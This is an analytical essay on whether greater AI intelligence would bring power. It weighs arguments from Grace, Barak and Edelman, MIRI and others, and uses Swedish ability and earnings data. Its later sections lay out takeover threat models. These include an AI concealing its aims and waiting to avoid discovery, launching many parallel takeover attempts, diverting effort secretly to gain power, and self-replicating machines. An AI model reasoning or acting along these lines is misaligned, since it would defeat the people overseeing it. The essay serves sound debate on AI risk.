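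In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the inference that greater intelligence leads to power. They argue that people became powerful through technology, not changes in their brains, and that few important tasks resemble chess, where machines far outperform people. They think trained people are already close to the limit at forecasting events such as elections and at persuading others to act against their own interests, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them at either.

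Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has narrowly held so far. The best AI systems match the best human teams but have not clearly passed them. Bots on Metaculus trailed the professionals by 20 points in 2025. If they come to lead by 20 points, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about the limit on forecasting skill.

AI systems have beaten even coached elite debaters at persuasion, but they only tied when researchers held them to human speed and length. These experiments mostly measured opinions, and none involved asking people to do something clearly against their interests. In the closest test, people could give part of a bonus to charity, and the donors may have been happy to give.

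Even if both ceilings are low, other skills may have higher ones. Hacking seems to be one of these skills, since the newest models broke into a simulated company network that an earlier model had failed to break into on every attempt.

Barak and Edelman raise a broader objection in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI systems will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. But they expect a much smaller advantage in long-term strategy, because the world is so unpredictable that, far enough ahead, even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. If they are right, a company would gain little from an AI chief executive, even though it would gain a great deal from an AI engineer.

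They also expect long-term strategy to be hard to learn. If a system gets a reward only when it completes a plan, and each step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, it will complete a 10-step plan about 35 percent of the time but a 50-step plan only 0.5 percent of the time, so it will rarely have a success to learn from. A company also can't go back and try a merger differently, the way a chess program can replay a position any number of times with different moves.

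The growth of time horizons is some evidence against this. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from the present 27 hours, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in under two years. But METR's longest tasks have checkable answers, and Barak and Edelman always expected AI to do well at such tasks. A system that ran a real business for a year and beat good human managers would be much stronger evidence.

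A better reply is that long-range plans may not be necessary. If one company grows 2 percent more each week than its rival, it will be 2.8 times as large after a year, even if nobody there plans more than a week ahead. *Complexity no Bar to AI* likewise objects that arguments from diminishing returns overlook how much a small advantage in intelligence can sometimes bring. One of Barak and Edelman's readers pointed out that an AI system needs only one elaborate plan that works. Another doubted that scientists think in shorter terms than executives, since mathematicians may pursue one programme for decades while many companies plan only for the next quarter.

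Some of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining it as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Patel now thinks that definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel accepts that an AI system could have a politician's skills, but points out that companies are training AI for work such as coding, which isn't strongly correlated with power.

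Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nerds don't run the world. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they use "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice, including charisma. This broad definition makes it much easier to argue that intelligence brings power, but harder to show that AI systems will soon have far more of it than people, because excellent results in coding and mathematics are no longer enough evidence.

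An AI system wouldn't have to be better at everything to gain control. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish misjudges, although it still easily beats any human. In *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be silly to call two siblings equals if one is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand. But a single weakness can matter a great deal if an opponent finds it. Human experts have beaten superhuman Go programs by exploiting such weaknesses.

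### Humans with AI tools

People in a conflict with AI would have AI of their own. Barak and Edelman therefore compare two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. They distinguish short-term systems, which produce things people can judge on their own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from long-term systems, which pursue a strategy for years. They argue that humans would lose control only if long-term systems were far more useful in several key fields.

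Barak and Edelman doubt that a large skill advantage leads to control, partly because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. People needed thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can follow it. Similarly, an AI adviser could explain a plan that no human would have thought of, and people could decide whether to adopt it. People could also use AI to build software with mathematically proven security, which would reduce a hostile AI's advantage in hacking.

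Grace calls human-level capability a moving target for the same reason. In 2015, an AI agent that makes pictures would have been much faster than an artist, but it would perhaps be hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of late 2022. She expects agents to keep an advantage mainly in brief tasks. Being quick at mental arithmetic may help someone buy cheaper groceries, but it helps less with a large financial decision, when there is time to get out a calculator.

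Yudkowsky and Soares consider improving people's brains as a different way to keep up. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built in 1908 to race the Model T. This is a good argument against relying on brain implants but a weaker one against tools, because a person can match a car's speed by driving it.

The person in a human-AI team may become its slowest part, however. Barak and Edelman mention that in the 1990s and 2000s, people playing with chess engines consistently beat engines playing alone. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. One of Grace's readers generalized that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems will beat a person paired with one. Correspondence players with engines still draw nearly all their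 games, but that is because chess allows a careful player to draw, an option that a company losing customers to a faster rival doesn't have.

People also need tools they can trust. If a tool shares the goals of the system it is meant to help defeat, it adds to the other side's strength. For this reason, MIRI thinks plans to use unsafe AI to make AI safe are unsound. Barak and Edelman's point about checking is a partial answer, since a proof or a program that passes a strict test is useful whoever wrote it. But it doesn't cover advice that nobody can check in time, such as whether to believe an ally during a war.

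### How skill would bring resources and influence

Grace's main objection is that people owe their power to shared knowledge and cooperation, not to individual intelligence. She compares a Stone Age genius, who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American benefits from discoveries shared and accumulated over thousands of years, and from banks, messages and markets that let huge numbers of people work together. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later, not because he was cleverer.

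Grace thinks an AI system twice as intelligent as any human would get a somewhat larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology twice as good. Her best example is the Manhattan Project, which still took 100,000 people several years even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it.

Suppose the project needed three years and its work could be divided evenly. A newcomer who did as much as a thousand ordinary staff members would have shortened it by 1 percent, or 11 days. But work doesn't always divide evenly, and Grace allows for cases where progress depends on the most able person. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, having them work together doesn't help. The first AI system to solve a problem of difficulty 10 would then outperform the whole profession while being only slightly better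 than the best mathematician.

A person's power also depends on whether others employ, pay, listen to or elect them, and AI systems may have no wages, property or vote. If their owners sell the systems' work and keep the money, the systems don't accumulate resources by doing it well. Employers may also prefer a slightly less capable person to a system whose aims they can't verify.

Grace thinks AI systems are probably better than people at learning from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with each other. Her objection therefore implies that their power depends more on what people let them do than it does in the usual argument, but not that they are weaker.

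Patel reaches a similar conclusion from history. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel attributes power to the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate, and expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways. Skill would still bring resources on this account, but through cooperation and commerce, and the resources would go to the companies. Whether the AI systems or the companies' shareholders then had control would depend on which of them could overrule the other.

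### Ability, income and office among humans

If intelligence readily brought power, the most intelligent people should be the most powerful. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only somewhat smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not have major influence in the world.

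Sweden has unusually good data, because nearly all young men used to take a cognitive test for military service. Barak and Edelman reproduce these averages for men from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues:

| Occupation | Cognitive score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings in kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
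| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of large companies, who earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this as evidence that raw ability matters less for long-term decisions than for medicine or law. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent.

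In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the cognitive test scores and pay of 59,000 Swedish men. Scores rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above average. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

These averages can make ability look less important than it is. Suppose the scores of large-company chief executives follow a bell curve with the same spread as everyone else's but a mean 0.85 standard deviations higher. A man 3 standard deviations above average would then be about 13 times as likely as an average man to run a large company. Among chief executives, the heads of larger companies also scored higher. The plateau suggests that the advantage is smaller at the very top, but the test measures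 this poorly because its scores only run from 1 to 9. The top score covers roughly the best 4 percent, so a very able man and the ablest in the country would both score 9.

People also choose their occupations. A brilliant student who becomes a doctor may not have wanted to run a company, and the data can't show how well that student would have run one.

A more serious limitation is that the Swedish data covers only humans, who differ little from one another. They all thought at roughly the same speed, worked perhaps 50 hours a week and could not be copied. A typical member of parliament and a typical doctor differ by half a standard deviation. A difference that small doesn't show what a system could do if it were further above the doctor than the doctor is above a chimpanzee.

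Grace disputes that the human range is narrow. In chess, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best and worst players, while she quotes guesses of 400 to 2,800 points for the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. MIRI points out that Go programs, by contrast, went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best within a year. The chess figures show that the human range can be wide compared with the range of skill below it, but they don't show how it compares with the range above.

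Comparisons between species cover a wider range of ability but are harder to interpret. Grace observes that elephants don't rule gnats, despite being cleverer. Humans do have power over elephants, but Grace, like Barak and Edelman, attributes much of it to language and shared knowledge. The human evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that a system slightly cleverer than the best person would gain control by being clever, but we can infer little from it about a system far outside the human range.

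### The human head start

Humans start with nearly all the world's money, weapons, factories and legal authority. Grace separates two assumptions about what happens next. One is that whoever has more control today will have an even larger share tomorrow, which would favour humans. The other is that the more intelligent side will increase its share even if its rival has more of everything else. She knows of no good reason to believe either.

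An AI system trying to take over would also depend on people, because power stations, chip factories and the mines that supply them all need workers. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* argues that both sides can lose a conflict, and that a system that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably doom itself. To survive, it would first have to build or capture an economy that could run without people.

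MIRI expects a superhuman system to solve this with very small machines or engineered microorganisms that copy themselves. Growing from one gram to a million tonnes takes only 40 doublings. That is less than six weeks if each doubling takes a day, but more than three years if each takes a month, and people might notice in that time. Bacteria can double within an hour when they have enough food, but they don't build power stations. The time needed to get from microorganisms to working industry therefore matters more than how fast the microorganisms multiply.

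People can also change the rules. In the discussion of titotal's chess experiment, one reader argued that a determined outsider could easily bring down human institutions. The reader cited Operation Bernhard, a German plan to forge British banknotes in the Second World War, and said a more ruthless enemy could have used it to destroy the currency. Another reader replied that Britain could have restored people's balances from tax and bank records and then issued a safer note. Institutions that look fragile can survive because the people in them improvise, but this takes time and works only if people know they are under attack.

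### Copies, speed and other advantages

Several replies to these objections don't require any single AI system to be much more intelligent than a person. These replies support different parts of the argument, and people can look for evidence against each reply.

| Advantage | What it supports | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies | AI systems can gain resources and influence | Large teams of copies achieve little more than small ones |
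| Speed | Humans with tools can't keep up | Companies without human managers finish projects no sooner than companies with them |
| Coordination | AI systems can gain resources and influence | Copies often work against each other, or report each other to people |
| Many routes to a goal | AI systems can overcome the human head start | The same few defences stop most kinds of attack |
| Waiting | AI systems can overcome the human head start | Developers reliably find hidden aims that they have planted in test systems |
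| Power that people hand over | AI systems can gain influence and overcome the head start | Institutions regularly take tasks back from AI without serious harm |

The most direct answer to the example of von Neumann is that AI systems can be copied. A hundred thousand copies of a competent scientist might be able to replace the Manhattan Project, even though one genius couldn't. Grace accepts that the total amount of thinking matters. She writes that AI systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. It also matters how much of that thinking serves the systems' own aims. If Greenblatt's workforce, equivalent to 4 billion people, secretly spent 1 percent of its effort on gaining power, that would equal the work of 40 million people. However, the systems would have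 to run on computers that people own.

Speed helps less when the work has to wait for something. MIRI concedes that a car 100 times as fast wouldn't let anyone shop for groceries 100 times as fast. Suppose experiments take up 10 percent of the time in a research project and thinking takes the rest. By Amdahl's law, thinking 10,000 times as fast speeds up the project only about tenfold. MIRI answers that a fast thinker can plan so carefully that it needs fewer experiments, as the designers of space probes do. If better planning cut the time spent on experiments to a tenth, the project would go about 100 times as fast. Careful thought can surely replace more experiments in some fields than in others, and drug trials look like a harder case than software.

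Grace's comparison with corporations shows why coordination might matter. Large corporations pursue goals and can do far more than any individual, but they haven't taken over the world. One likely reason is that they consist of people, who can quit, leak documents or refuse an order. Thousands of copies of one AI system might have no dissenters. But copies with different instructions might pursue different goals, and all the copies would share any flaw in the system.

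MIRI also argues that a superhuman system could try many ways of taking over at the same time, and that only one would need to work. If twenty independent attempts each have a 5 percent chance of success, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But failed attempts can expose the system. If it makes the attempts one after another, and each failure has a 50 percent chance of getting it discovered and shut down, its overall chance of success falls below 10 percent. The argument is therefore strongest when failures look like accidents, or when the attempts happen too quickly for anyone to react.

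A system that expects to lose today can wait. One reader of titotal's post objected that a war in which people catch a weak AI early is unlikely, because the AI wouldn't reveal itself until it was sure of winning. But developers may discover or replace the system while it waits. Suppose it would have a 10 percent chance of success now and a 50 percent chance in three years. Waiting raises its overall chance to about 17 percent if developers have a 30 percent chance each year of discovering or replacing it, but lowers it to about 6 percent if they have a 50 percent chance each year. A delay also gives people time to build another powerful system with different goals, which MIRI considers one of the few real threats to the first.

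Control could also pass to AI systems without a fight. Companies and governments may give them more and more decisions because they are cheaper or better than the alternative. MIRI expects this to make advanced AI increasingly hard to shut down. Grace imagines another way, in which AI systems who are excellent speakers convince people that AIs are an oppressed minority who deserve power. In both cases people would be giving away their head start, so the systems wouldn't have to overcome it by force. AI that was only moderately better than an official could end up with the official's job. But an institution that hands over a task still has control if it keeps the right to take the task back and can use that right.
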